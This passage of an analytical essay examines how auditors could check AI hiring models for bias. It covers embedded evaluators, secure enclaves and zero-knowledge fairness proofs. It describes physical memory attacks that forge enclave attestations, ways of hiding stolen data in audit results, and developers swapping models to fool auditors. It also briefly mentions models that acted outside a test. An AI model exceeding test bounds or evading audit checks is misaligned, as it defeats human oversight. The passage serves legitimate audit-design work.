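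*Frontier AI Auditing* cites Enron as an example of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. At AAL-3, it would require someone other than the audited company to pay the auditor. Bias auditors have the same problem on a smaller scale whenever an employer chooses and pays the firm that checks its hiring software.

Control over publication varies too. In METR's spring pilot, the companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control over the report, according to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. OpenAI could redact the Hugging Face report, but METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes otherwise. At Anthropic, METR's embedded team can publish its conclusions without a veto, according to Boero (2026) in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez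 Anthropic*, but the company can require redactions.

Those redactions can be extensive. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, disclose that there were redactions, and list which important evidence it could and could not discuss. That is much better than silent editing, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement. METR says that much of the hidden evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

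Before starting, a bias auditor should agree with the developer on what can be published. The size of a gap is useless to a rival laboratory, so the developer would have little excuse for removing it from the report. But if the auditor calculated the gap from internal data, a contract that covers all non-public information might allow the developer to remove it. The contract should therefore guarantee that the auditor can publish the selection rates, the sample sizes, the margins of error and the name of the model version. It could also adopt a rule that *Frontier AI Auditing* takes from financial auditing: if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor may count the refusal against it. In the hiring case, the developer withheld old résumés on safety grounds, and the auditor could probably count that against it under this rule.

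Auditors currently have little power to insist on any of this. Bucknall and colleagues point out that outside evaluations depend on voluntary agreements, so a developer that dislikes the terms can refuse to take part. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

### Whether discrimination is in scope

So far, these arrangements have mostly served purposes other than fairness audits. Anthropic listed Accenture's work as evaluating and attacking Anthropic's models, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards, and did not mention discrimination. METR's pilot was about agents that might cause harm on purpose, its Hugging Face inquiry was about hacking, and its November assessment was about how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. Because none of these was a bias audit, the case for giving fairness auditors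 the same access rests on analogy.

*Frontier AI Auditing* divides the risks auditors should cover into four categories: intentional misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and "emergent social phenomena" such as emotional dependence on chatbots. None explicitly includes discrimination either. It could arguably count as unintended behaviour, which includes errors that harm third parties, since a rejected job applicant is a third party. But the fuller definition focuses on behaviour that could plausibly cause large-scale harm. A small gap in callbacks between groups of applicants might qualify if thousands of employers used the same model, but probably wouldn't if only one did.

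Auditors under this proposal would also verify a company's claims about its own safety and security, and compare its practices with its policies and the applicable regulations. If a developer claimed in a safety document that its model treats men and women alike, an auditor could reasonably check that. The auditor would have less basis for checking if the developer had made no such claim.

The proposal also covers only companies that develop frontier models, not those that use them, and recommends other kinds of assessment for particular high-risk settings. So even a perfect audit of the developer would not examine the employer's instructions to the model, the vendor's filters or the cut-off score, each of which can produce a disparity.

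The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models seems to have a similar gap. It requires signatories to give outside evaluators appropriate access, and Charnock and colleagues built their access levels around that requirement. But they take the main risks it covers to be weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. If a bias auditor cited the code to request access, a company might well reply that it doesn't cover hiring.

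Adding fairness checks to the work of an evaluator already inside the company would take little effort. The evaluator could check which model serves an employer's account, read the company's internal bias tests and ask why it chose them. The extra security risk would be small, because the company already trusts this person with much more sensitive things. However, evaluators who are good at testing for cyberattacks may know little about employment law or survey statistics. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face made a related point about the METR agreement, according to EconoTimes, saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Even an evaluator with an employee's level of access may well be unable to see the lawyers' files. Workday was able to withhold its bias tests from the plaintiffs because its lawyers had directed them.

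### Good at finding problems, unproven at preventing leaks

Decent evidence already shows that people with deep access find things outsiders would miss. The best example for an auditor is Anthropic's estimate of how much AI was speeding up its research. In August 2026, the company said publicly that the speedup had not yet reached a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same report expressed less certainty, giving a central estimate just below 2 and calling it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

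The public wording misled readers, though nobody had lied. The same could easily happen in a hiring audit. A company whose impact ratio was 0.81, with a margin of error of 0.05, could truthfully report a result above the four-fifths threshold. An auditor who saw the internal figures would know that the true ratio might well be below the threshold.

METR also disagreed with Anthropic on a judgement call about whether the company's July models had crossed an early warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought they might already have, though it agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models were low. After reviewing Anthropic's February report earlier, METR (2026) expected the company to change the public version. These cases suggest that evaluators can work closely with a developer and still contradict it, at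 least when they are free to publish.

They do not show that the access was necessary for every finding, since nobody gave a second team less access to the same material. Anthropic's experiment with hidden objectives made that comparison, but with only four teams and no outside organisation's reputation at stake. A similar experiment on bias would be fairly cheap. A developer could plant a subtle hiring bias in a model, give one group of auditors a customer account and another group embedded access, and see which group found it.

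The evidence that these arrangements prevent leaks is much weaker. Charnock and colleagues call leaks by evaluators unlikely, but they base this on safeguards that work in other industries rather than on a record of AI evaluations. The incidents at the AI Security Institute and Irregular involved models that acted outside a test, so they are little evidence of whether evaluators keep secrets. The six METR employees inside Anthropic had been there for only a few weeks when they published their November reports.

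Even a spotless record would take a long time to become convincing. If *n* evaluators each complete a placement and none leaks anything, the highest leak rate per placement that is still consistent with this, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 20 clean placements, the true leak rate could still be as high as 14%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 clean placements. The calculation assumes that someone would notice any leak. Access logs may show that an evaluator copied a file, but not that the evaluator remembered a training method and mentioned it to a friend at another company.

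For this reason, a bias auditor should probably turn down some of the access that an embedded evaluator is offered. An auditor who never sees the training code can't reveal it, and a hiring audit seldom needs it. The auditor could ask for a desk at the company, the records that show which model served which customer, the internal bias tests, and an account that accepts only résumés. A developer can grant all of this without giving anyone a way to steal the weights. Each side would still have to trust the other, because the developer could read the test cases and the auditor could break the rules. Hardware that enforces the agreement would reduce the need for that trust.

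## Running audits inside secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor, designed to run a program on data without letting the machine's operator read it. If an auditor and a developer both send their confidential data into one, the test can run there without either side seeing what the other sent. In the hiring case, this would hide the weights from the auditor and the test résumés from the developer. That would solve most of the mutual privacy problem, as long as the hardware works as its makers promise.

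### From encrypted weights to a signed result

Google used enclaves in 2026 to let outsiders test one of its models. The method, which Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) describe in *Double Blind Evals*, relies on secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each chip. The chip derives a private key from them and uses it to sign statements. The manufacturer publishes certificates so that anyone can check whether a signature came from a genuine chip. A hiring audit would go roughly as follows:

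1. The developer or the auditor starts an enclave. The chip creates a temporary key, uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, and destroys the key when the enclave stops.
2. The chip computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of each layer of software as it loads, and signs the list. This signed statement is the attestation. Both sides check the signature and compare the hashes with those of the software they agreed to use.
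3. If everything matches, the developer sends the weights over an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave. The auditor sends the test résumés and the scoring program in the same way.
4. Each side reviews the code that the other has submitted, and nothing runs until both approve.
5. The program puts the résumés through the model and releases only what the two sides agreed on, such as the approval rates for men and women. The enclave then shuts down.

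*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) adds a second signature at the end of the audit, which ties the hashes of the model, the test data and the audit program to the result. The enclave publishes this signature in a public log. Anyone could then check that a particular file of weights had a gap of 9 percentage points on a particular test, without seeing the weights or the test.

A hash is only useful if both sides know which software it stands for. The software should therefore be open source, and everyone who compiles it should get an identical file. Otherwise a developer could get a valid signature on a program that copies the résumés and sends them to the developer's engineers.

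Developers may not want to show anyone the code that runs their model, and auditors may want to hide how they score the answers. Trask and colleagues let each side hide parts of its code if an automatic check confirms that the hidden parts call only functions on an approved list. The list would include multiplying two tables of numbers but not opening a network connection.

### Whom each side still has to trust

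Both sides have to trust the chipmakers. Intel or AMD usually makes the main processor, and Nvidia makes the GPU, which does most of a large model's calculations. The company that makes the processor also writes its lowest layer of software, which outsiders cannot rebuild, and controls the certificates behind the signatures. According to Trask and colleagues, whoever runs the machine would have to collude with the manufacturer to read the data or fake a result.

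In Google's pilot, the auditor, a nonprofit called AVERI, still had to trust Google. Google owned both the model and the cloud service, and its systems signed and verified the attestation. AVERI also could not inspect all the code that ran the model, because replacing the proprietary parts would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knowingly accepted these limits, which seems reasonable for a first attempt. But the arrangement protects better against an accidental leak of the test prompts than against a developer determined to cheat.

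Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on hardware from several manufacturers, so that readers can rely on whichever they trust. This makes the result more credible but puts the weights and test cases at greater risk, because a failure in any one of the systems would expose them.

### How much can leave with the results

An enclave can keep the weights in partly because they are so large. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up

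1,000,000,000,000 × 1 byte = 1 terabyte

If the auditor leaves with a four-byte score for each of 10,000 résumés, the results take up

10,000 × 4 bytes = 40 kilobytes

The model's weights are 25 million times larger than one audit report. If a malicious program filled every score with stolen weights, an auditor who ran the test once a day would need about 68,000 years to extract them all. Stealing only the last layer would also be slow, since in LLaMA 65B that layer would fill more than 6,000 reports at one byte per weight.

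Forty kilobytes can still hold about 7,000 words of English, enough for smaller secrets such as a model's standing instructions or a description of a training method. A dishonest auditor could write a program that hides this text in the last digits of the scores, and the developer might well miss it. Releasing only a "yes" or "no" for each résumé would cut the results to 1.25 kilobytes, and releasing only the two approval rates would leave almost no room to hide anything.

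Accurate results can also reveal confidential information. Suppose the auditor tests 400 real applicants and learns that the model approved 120, then adds one more and learns that it approved 121. The auditor now knows that the model approved the last applicant. The two sides can prevent this by limiting how much the tested groups may overlap. A hiring audit does not need the model's written answers. Those answers are a bigger worry in audits of dangerous capabilities, because a few pages of good instructions for a weapon could do more harm than a fragment of the model's weights.

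These audits assume that only the results leave the enclave. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warn in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that when many GPUs work together, the timing of their messages might reveal something about the model's design.

A fixed test is fairly easy to approve because the developer can read one program and know in advance what it will output. An auditor exploring a model's activations has to see each result before choosing the next request. Each new request needs another review, and results that are harmless on their own might reveal a lot together. Approving a list of functions is not enough, since a function that averages activations over 5,000 résumés can also be run on one résumé and return its activations. The developer and auditor could agree on a set of calculations, a minimum group size and a cap on total output. The auditor could then explore quite a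 lot, but might still miss a problem that nobody anticipated when choosing the calculations.

### What the pilots ran

The nonprofit OpenMined develops PySyft, the software that handled submissions and approvals in Google's pilot. OpenMined had first tried the idea in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype separately, on Amazon's cloud.

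| | OpenMined's first pilot, 2024 | Schnabl and colleagues, 2025 | Google's pilot, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, at most 1.5 billion parameters | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits each | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, size undisclosed |
| Hardware | Nvidia H100 GPU | Ordinary processor, no GPU | One Nvidia H100 GPU |
| Task | Five rows of a biology dataset | 500 prompts on each of three tests: general knowledge, summarising and toxic replies | Private prompts on weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime; a second set on harmful content in Singapore |
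| Slowdown | Under 5% by Nvidia's figure, not measured | 10% against the same processor cores without an enclave; 110-fold against a GPU | Under 5% by Nvidia's figure, not measured |
| Weights | Public stand-in for Anthropic's models | Public | Real and proprietary |

In the 2024 pilot, preparing, approving and running one computation took 28 minutes with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 71 seconds of that, and the rest went on preparation and approval. At that rate, an auditor with 50 follow-up questions would need about 23 hours of meetings. Both files were public, so the pilot did not show whether either organisation would trust an enclave with confidential files. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the pilot missed this central goal.

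The prototype on Amazon's cloud was slow mainly because it had no GPU. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 2.04 on the same number of processor cores without an enclave and 202 on a GPU. A 100-token answer would take nearly a minute instead of half a second. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues put the cost at 21.7 times that of a GPU, but this matches their price for the processor without an enclave. They expected a version with a secure GPU to reduce the overhead to as little as fivefold, still far above Nvidia's 5%.

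They also had to compress the model to fit it into memory. The compressed version scored 51.4% on the general knowledge test, while the full version scored 58.9% on a GPU, though the two runs also differed in other settings. Their method lets the chip certify that a compressed model came from a particular full model, so a developer can have the compressed version audited and sell the full one. That would be risky for a fairness audit because, if compression can change a knowledge score, it might also change the gap between a model's results for men and women, which would matter to an auditor with a tolerance of 3 percentage points.

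Google's pilot is the best evidence that companies will use enclaves for real secrets. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that the evaluators could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the evaluators' prompts. AVERI drew its prompts from a reserve that no model had ever processed. Its staff decrypted and judged the model's answers, rather than receiving only a few totals. But Trask and colleagues did not publish the scores or the number of prompts, so it is hard to tell how demanding the test was. Like the 2024 team, they found that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing.

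The next technical problem is that larger models don't fit on one GPU. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter would need at least 13 of them just to hold the weights. Schnabl and colleagues wrote in 2025 that secure GPUs could not yet work together. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips can work together because they encrypt the links between GPUs, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). Trask and colleagues plan to try clusters next.

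None of the three projects measured a gap between groups of people or looked at activations. Schnabl and colleagues listed BBQ, a test for social bias in answers to questions, as a typical benchmark but did not run it. A hiring audit should be easier to run than most of what they did try, because each answer is a single word. Medicine may offer a closer precedent, since applicants' records need much the same protection as patients' records. Google Cloud and MLCommons, the industry group whose prompts AVERI used, now let hospitals test medical models on patient data inside enclaves without exposing the data or the model's code (Mitchell, 2026, *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests*). NIST, the US standards agency, is also working with OpenMined on secure evaluations and hopes to use what it learns in voluntary standards.

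### Attacks with a device on the memory

In 2025, researchers published three attacks on enclaves, each using a small device placed between the processor and its memory. A team from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built one of these devices for less than €50 and used it to extract sensitive data from servers protected by Intel's and AMD's technology. Their attack, Battering RAM, and a second one, WireTap, worked only with an older type of memory.

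The third, TEE.fail, also works with the newer type, and therefore on the latest Intel and AMD enclaves. Researchers at Purdue University and Georgia Tech used a device costing under $1,000 to extract the keys that sign attestations, according to SecurityWeek. With these keys, someone could run an AI model with no protection and still produce a validly signed attestation that it ran in an enclave. This breaks Nvidia's attestation too, because Nvidia's system relies on the main processor.

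The attacker needs physical access to the machine and control of the core of its operating system. According to an account quoted in Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the attack takes three minutes. An auditor who rents the machine over the internet could not carry it out, but a technician in the data centre might.

Intel and AMD replied that they had never promised to stop physical attacks of this kind. Intel maintains that position in *TEE.fail* (2025), and AMD adds in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix. *PAL\*M* (2026), a proposal for attesting the properties of large generative models, also doesn't cover attackers who tap the memory or swap the GPUs. The chipmakers' position is consistent, but it gives an auditor little reassurance, because the person with physical access usually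 works for the machine's operator, whom the enclave is meant to keep out.

Restricting physical access to a server is not always enough to protect it. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted the secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan, an older server processor. Auditors should probably refuse attestations from that generation of chips.

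### When the developer owns the machine

What a physical attack could accomplish depends on who owns the machine. If the auditor owns it, a thief at the audit firm could try to read the weights straight from memory, and keeping the official results small would not prevent this. The developer of a model that could help with a major cyberattack has good reason to refuse this arrangement, with or without an enclave.

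If the developer owns the machine, the weights never leave its control, and the audit adds almost no risk of theft. But the developer could attack its own hardware to read the test résumés, or forge an attestation and run the test on a fairer model. Forgery would be worse, because the auditor can replace leaked résumés but might never discover a false result. Either would take deliberate tampering by staff who knew what they were doing, and a company might hesitate to do that even if it was willing to change 18 answers on a server.

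So when the developer owns the hardware, the enclave mainly protects the auditor, since ordinary queries would keep the weights just as safe.

A neutral data centre would keep both sides away from the hardware. Its operator would have little reason to fake a hiring audit, but its staff would be more people who might steal the weights. For the most dangerous models, the developer's own data centre seems the better choice, perhaps with the auditor present when the machine starts and free to inspect it without notice. If the hardware fails there, the likely result is a bad audit rather than a stolen model. If the test is fixed and the results are small, this arrangement comes close to refuting the third premise, that no arrangement gives the auditor deep access without raising the risk of theft or misuse. It could include some white-box work, such as comparing the average activations for men's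 and women's résumés, though nobody has yet shown that this works on a frontier model.

### What a fairness audit gains

If the hardware is secure, an enclave keeps the developer's and the auditor's confidential data hidden from each other and proves which weights file was tested. A cryptographic commitment alone cannot prove this. Zero-knowledge proofs can, without relying on a chipmaker, but they are much slower.

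An enclave cannot check whether a test is sound. It would sign a result from an unrepresentative sample just as it would any other, and the New York audit that used random numbers as scores could have had a valid signature.

The test also doesn't show which model customers get, because the developer could still serve a different one from its ordinary machines. Schnabl and colleagues propose running the deployed model in an enclave too. That enclave would load only weights whose hash matched the audited model's, and would return every answer with a signed record linking the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit result. An employer could save these records, and a rejected applicant's lawyer could later use them to check whether the audited model had made the decision.

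This would be a strong safeguard against swapped models, but the developer would have to run every customer's requests in enclaves. A 5% slowdown would probably be tolerable, but the prototype's overhead would not. As with commitments, the hashes would have to cover the model's standing instructions and filters. Each update would then break the link to the old audit, which is inconvenient but appropriate. The signed record would still not cover any cut-off score that the vendor's software applies afterwards.

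## Proving fairness without revealing the model

Enclaves are fast, but both sides have to trust the company that made the chip. A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead. It lets a developer convince an auditor that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. In the hiring case, the secret data would be the weights, and the statement could be that the model's approval rates for men and women differ by at most 3 percentage points. The auditor would receive nothing that could help a thief rebuild the model, so if such proofs were practical for frontier models, they would be a strong counterexample to the third premise.

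### What the developer proves

A proof of fairness could go as follows:

1. The developer publishes a cryptographic commitment *c* to the weights.
2. The auditor and developer agree on the test résumés, the groups to compare, the measure of bias and a threshold θ.
3. The developer runs the committed model on the résumés and records each step of the calculation in whole numbers, because these proofs need exact arithmetic.
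4. The developer turns this record into a proof and sends it to the auditor.
5. The auditor checks the proof against *c*, which doesn't require the weights.

In symbols, the developer claims to know weights W and a random number r such that

c = Commit(W, r) and | (1/n₁) Σ f_W(x) over group 1 − (1/n₀) Σ f_W(x) over group 0 | ≤ θ

Here f_W(x) is the decision of the model with weights W on résumé x, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of résumés in the two groups. In words, when the model with the committed weights judges these résumés, its approval rates for the two groups differ by at most θ. The random number r stops anyone from testing guesses about the weights against the published commitment *c*.

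The auditor can catch a false claim without repeating the calculation because the proof expresses the calculation as equations between polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree *d* or less can agree at no more than *d* points. If the auditor compares them at a point chosen at random from *p* possible points, a false equation passes the check with a probability of at most *d*/*p*. With a degree of one million and 2⁶⁴ possible points, that is about 5 in 100 trillion. The developer also mixes random numbers into the values it reveals, which hides the weights.

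In the hiring case, the model had a gap of 9 points on the 700 applicants. The developer could prove that the gap is at most 10 points but not that it is at most 3. If the developer sent no proof, the auditor would not know whether the model had failed or the developer had never tried, so a law or contract would have to require the attempt.

### Proofs for small models

Proving that a calculation was done correctly takes far more work than doing it, and the early systems handled tiny models. FairProof (Yadav et al., 2024) attaches to each decision a proof of individual fairness, meaning roughly that the model treats similar people similarly whatever their sex or race. *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) reports that this takes about four minutes per decision for a neural network with only 130 parameters. FairProof also doesn't measure the gap between groups, which a New York auditor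 would have to report.

OATH, a system by Franzese and colleagues, does prove that the gap is below a threshold. The company first proves this for its committed model on a private dataset. It then answers customers' questions almost as usual, in about 0.23 seconds each, and each customer gives the auditor a commitment to the question. Later, the auditor picks a random sample of these answers, and the company proves that they came from the committed model and that the gap was below the threshold.

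This design deals with two kinds of fairwashing, flattering samples and switched models, because the audit uses real customers' queries. The sample can also stay about the same size however many customers there are, as in an opinion poll. In one example, the sample contained 7,600 of a million answers. If the company had altered 0.1% of the million, a random sample of that size would include at least one altered answer 99.95% of the time.

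*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit et al., 2024) extends the idea to training with a system called ZKAudit. The developer commits to both the training data and the weights, and proves that training on that data produced those weights. It can then answer an auditor's question about the data or the model and prove that the answer is correct. An auditor could in principle ask how many training documents are in African American English without seeing any of them. The paper demonstrates ZKAudit on image classifiers and simple recommender systems, which are much smaller than frontier models.

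*FAIRZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) avoids proving any of the model's predictions, which let it produce a fairness proof for a network with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds.

| System | What the developer proves | Models tested | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairProof | The model treats people similar to this applicant alike | Neural networks with up to 130 parameters | About 4 minutes per decision |
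| OATH | The gap on customers' queries is below a threshold | Classifiers with up to 42.5 million parameters | 0.23 seconds when answering; 9.7 seconds per query on average in the audit of the largest |
| ZKAudit | The weights came from the committed data; the answer to an audit question is correct | Image classifiers and recommender systems | A proof of the training run, then one for each question |
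| FairZK | An upper bound on the gap, given statistics about the applicants | Logistic regression; neural networks with up to 47 million parameters | 343 seconds for the largest |

The running times of OATH and FairZK are hard to compare. Zhang and colleagues estimate that OATH would need 343,000 seconds, about four days, to audit a network with only 62,000 parameters. That figure covers an entire audit, while the 9.7 seconds that Franzese and colleagues report is an average per query. FairZK's largest network is only slightly bigger than OATH's, so FairZK's main advantage is speed.

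### How FairZK avoids the predictions

FairZK calculates a limit on the gap from the weights and a few statistics about the applicants. The simplest case is logistic regression, which multiplies each of an applicant's features by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. For this kind of model, Zhang and colleagues proved that

gap ≤ L × |⟨w, δ⟩| + 2L × ⟨|w|, Δ⟩

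The weights are w, and δ is the difference between the two groups' averages on each feature. Δ is the largest distance between anyone and their own group's average on each feature. The angle brackets mean multiplying the matching entries and adding the results, and L is 0.25, the steepest slope of the curve that converts totals to scores.

Suppose a model uses two features, experience with a weight of 0.4 and a test result with a weight of 0.2. The groups' averages differ by 0.5 on experience and 0.1 on the test, and nobody is more than 1 unit from their group's average on either. The first term is 0.25 × (0.20 + 0.02) = 0.055, and the second is 0.5 × (0.4 + 0.2) = 0.30. The developer can therefore prove that the gap is at most 35.5 points.

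The actual gap would probably be about 5 points. The bound is higher because its second term allows for the worst possible arrangement of applicants. Even if the groups had identical averages, the bound would be 30 points. An auditor with a tolerance of 3 points would learn almost nothing from this proof.

For a neural network, FairZK repeats a similar calculation at each layer, using the largest factor by which the layer can multiply a difference between the groups. If each of ten layers could double the difference, the bound would allow a 1,024-fold increase. A gap cannot exceed 1, so a bound above 1 guarantees nothing. Zhang and colleagues found that their bounds correlated closely with how fair the models were. The bounds might therefore be useful for ranking models, but even an accurate ranking does not show that a particular model is within a tolerance.

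The method is fast because it processes the weights only once, however many applicants there are. The developer finds each stretching factor with ordinary software, then proves only that the factor satisfies the equations that define it. FairZK was 3.1 to 1,789 times faster than the systems it was compared with, which prove individual predictions.

Besides being imprecise, the bound does not apply directly to decisions. The derivation compares average scores, which equal approval rates only if the model approves each person with a probability equal to their score. Suppose every man scored 0.51 and every woman 0.49, and the employer approved everyone above 0.5. The average scores would differ by 0.02, but the employer would approve all the men and none of the women.

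The statistics also have to describe the people who apply. Zhang and colleagues suggest using census figures, but applicants for an accounting job are not a typical sample of the population. Alternatively, a third party could calculate the statistics from a private dataset and prove it did so correctly. Neither option suits résumés well, because they are free text rather than a fixed list of numbers.

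### Keeping the auditor's data secret too

In a basic zero-knowledge proof, the auditor has to show the developer the test résumés. Secure multi-party computation can keep them secret, because it lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing each other their inputs.

PrivFair, a software library that Pentyala and colleagues released in 2022, uses this method for fairness audits. The auditor contributes the test data, including each person's group, and the company contributes the model. Both learn how the model performs on a fairness measure, without the company seeing the data or the auditor seeing the model's parameters.

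The usual technique is to split every number into random pieces. Suppose two servers keep only the last three digits of any sum. To add 40 and 25 in secret, the auditor splits 40 into 712 and 328, splits 25 into 530 and 495, and gives each server one piece of each number. The first server adds 712 and 530 and keeps 242. The second adds 328 and 495 to get 823. These two results add up to 1,065, and the last three digits give the correct total, 65. Neither server's pieces reveal the original numbers, because on their own they look like random numbers.

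Multiplication is harder because the servers must exchange messages, and a neural network does an enormous number of multiplications. The servers must also keep their pieces separate, because they could reconstruct everything by combining them. PrivFair's demonstrations used tables and images, so they are weak evidence that the method would work for a frontier model.

As with an enclave, the company could submit a fairer model than the one it sells. It could prove that the submitted model matches a published commitment, but someone would still have to check that customers' answers come from the same model. Franzese and colleagues describe an earlier design that checked this by running a secure computation for every customer, which would be hard to scale.

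### Proofs for language models

The largest language model in Goyal and colleagues' audit experiments had 72 billion parameters, about 1,500 times as many as FairZK's largest network. If proving time grew in proportion to size, a 343-second proof would take about six days. But FairZK has no bound for language models, so this comparison only illustrates the difference in size.

Proving each answer separately is a more promising approach, and it has become much faster. The largest clear example by late 2026 is FlashProve, an open-source prototype from Anthropic and academic collaborators. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that the provider commits to a model and then proves that each response came from it. The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model that uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token.

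On one H100 GPU, FlashProve takes 221 to 226 seconds to process a batch of 24 requests of up to 1,024 tokens each, or about 9 seconds per request (Razzaq, 2026, *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*). A request processed alone takes about 59 seconds. Proving takes roughly 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary use of the model, and checking one proof takes about 17 seconds without a GPU (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*).

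| System | Model | Time | Zero-knowledge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, 2024 | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds per answer | Yes |
| SLP, 2026 | 70 billion parameters | 1,259 seconds for 5 of the model's 163 blocks | No |
| Sable, 2026 | 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve, 2026 | 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion used per token | About 9 seconds per request in batches of 24 | Yes |

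The figures for zkLLM and SLP come from *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), and those for Sable come from *Sable* (Solberg, 2026). Sable proves the whole of a longer answer, but each proof reveals a little about the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights. A hiring audit with 10,000 résumés per group would need that many, so a developer would have good reason to insist on zero-knowledge proofs.

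None of these demonstrations measured bias. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) had already proposed combining proofs of many answers into a certificate for a test, and listed bias tests among the results users currently have to take on trust. FlashProve seems well suited to a hiring audit, because by default it proves only the model's most likely next token, and "yes" or "no" can be a single token. The auditor would see each answer and could calculate the gap without further cryptography.

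At 9 seconds each, 20,000 proofs would take about 52 hours on one H100, which probably costs a few hundred dollars at most to rent for that long. Each proof is 18.78 megabytes, so the auditor would have to download about 376 gigabytes. Proofs for the real decisions are affordable too. If the employer had 3,000 applicants, the developer could prove every decision in about eight hours. This would show that the audited model made those decisions, which neither an ordinary audit nor a copy of the weights can show. Cost would be more of a problem for a developer that wanted to prove every answer to every customer.

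These estimates assume a model like Maverick, and a closed frontier model could be more expensive. The 1,024-token limit is also tight, since it has to fit the résumé, job description and employer's instructions. The same kind of proof could cover longer texts, but it would take more work. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report from a workshop on verifying AI, calls real-time proofs for frontier models increasingly plausible in the coming years.

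### A proof about a copy of the model

FlashProve and Sable replace the model's ordinary arithmetic with exact whole-number calculations. Song objects that the proof then covers a substitute rather than the model customers use. Solberg reports that FlashProve's most likely token differed from the ordinary model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another.

Those texts were general prose, so the rate for hiring decisions could be quite different. If the two versions disagreed equally often about men and women, and in the same direction, the gap would hardly change. But if most of the disagreements turned rejections of women into approvals, the whole-number copy could pass with a tolerance of 3 points while the real model failed. An auditor could check this by sending the same résumés to both. The developer could also use the whole-number copy to serve the employer, which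 would remove the problem with some loss of accuracy.

Song proposes a third solution, in which the developer proves that randomly sampled parts of the ordinary calculation are correct to within a rounding tolerance. With the default settings, however, a developer could skip just under half of the computation and still pass. Tighter settings require more computation. The main demonstration of a complete reply used a model with 0.6 billion parameters and took 450 seconds of GPU time.

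Software errors are another possible weakness. FlashProve's developers used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove that one of their two checking programs accepts only valid statements. That program is slow, and auditors would normally use the faster one, which agreed with it on every test proof. Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't promise an exact match between the paper, the Lean version and the running code. This seems a smaller concern than the whole-number copy, because an auditor can recheck a few proofs with the slower program.

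### Which objections also apply to ordinary audits

The most common objection is that a proof is only as good as the data and fairness measure it uses. Ordinary audits have the same problem, but a proof may make it worse if people mistake certainty about the arithmetic for certainty about fairness, or if the data is secret and outsiders can't examine it. Choosing the résumés after the developer has committed to the weights helps the auditor, because the developer then can't adjust the model to suit them.

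A model can also pass a threshold while harming a smaller group. Suppose 100 people from each of four groups apply:

| | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 30% |
| Women | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 30% |
| Approval rate | 30% | 30% | |

The model approves White women twice as often as Black women, even though the gap is zero by sex and zero by race and the developer could truthfully prove both. An ordinary audit that reported only those two gaps would also miss this, but an auditor who kept the individual answers could later compare the four groups. With a proof that reveals only the total gap, the auditor would have to ask the developer for another proof. It is therefore better to agree on the smaller groups in advance, or to have the developer prove individual answers, as FlashProve does.

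The third objection, that a proof doesn't explain a bias, is correct. A developer can prove that a gap is below 3 points without anyone learning which phrases in a résumé lowered the scores. Black-box audits have much the same limitation. The objection is stronger when the alternative is white-box access, which lets an auditor investigate an unexpected result. An auditor could use ZKAudit to answer some follow-up questions, such as how often a dialect appears in the training data, but would have to think of each question first, and the developer would have to agree to answer it.

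## Auditing for bias with private logs and demographic data

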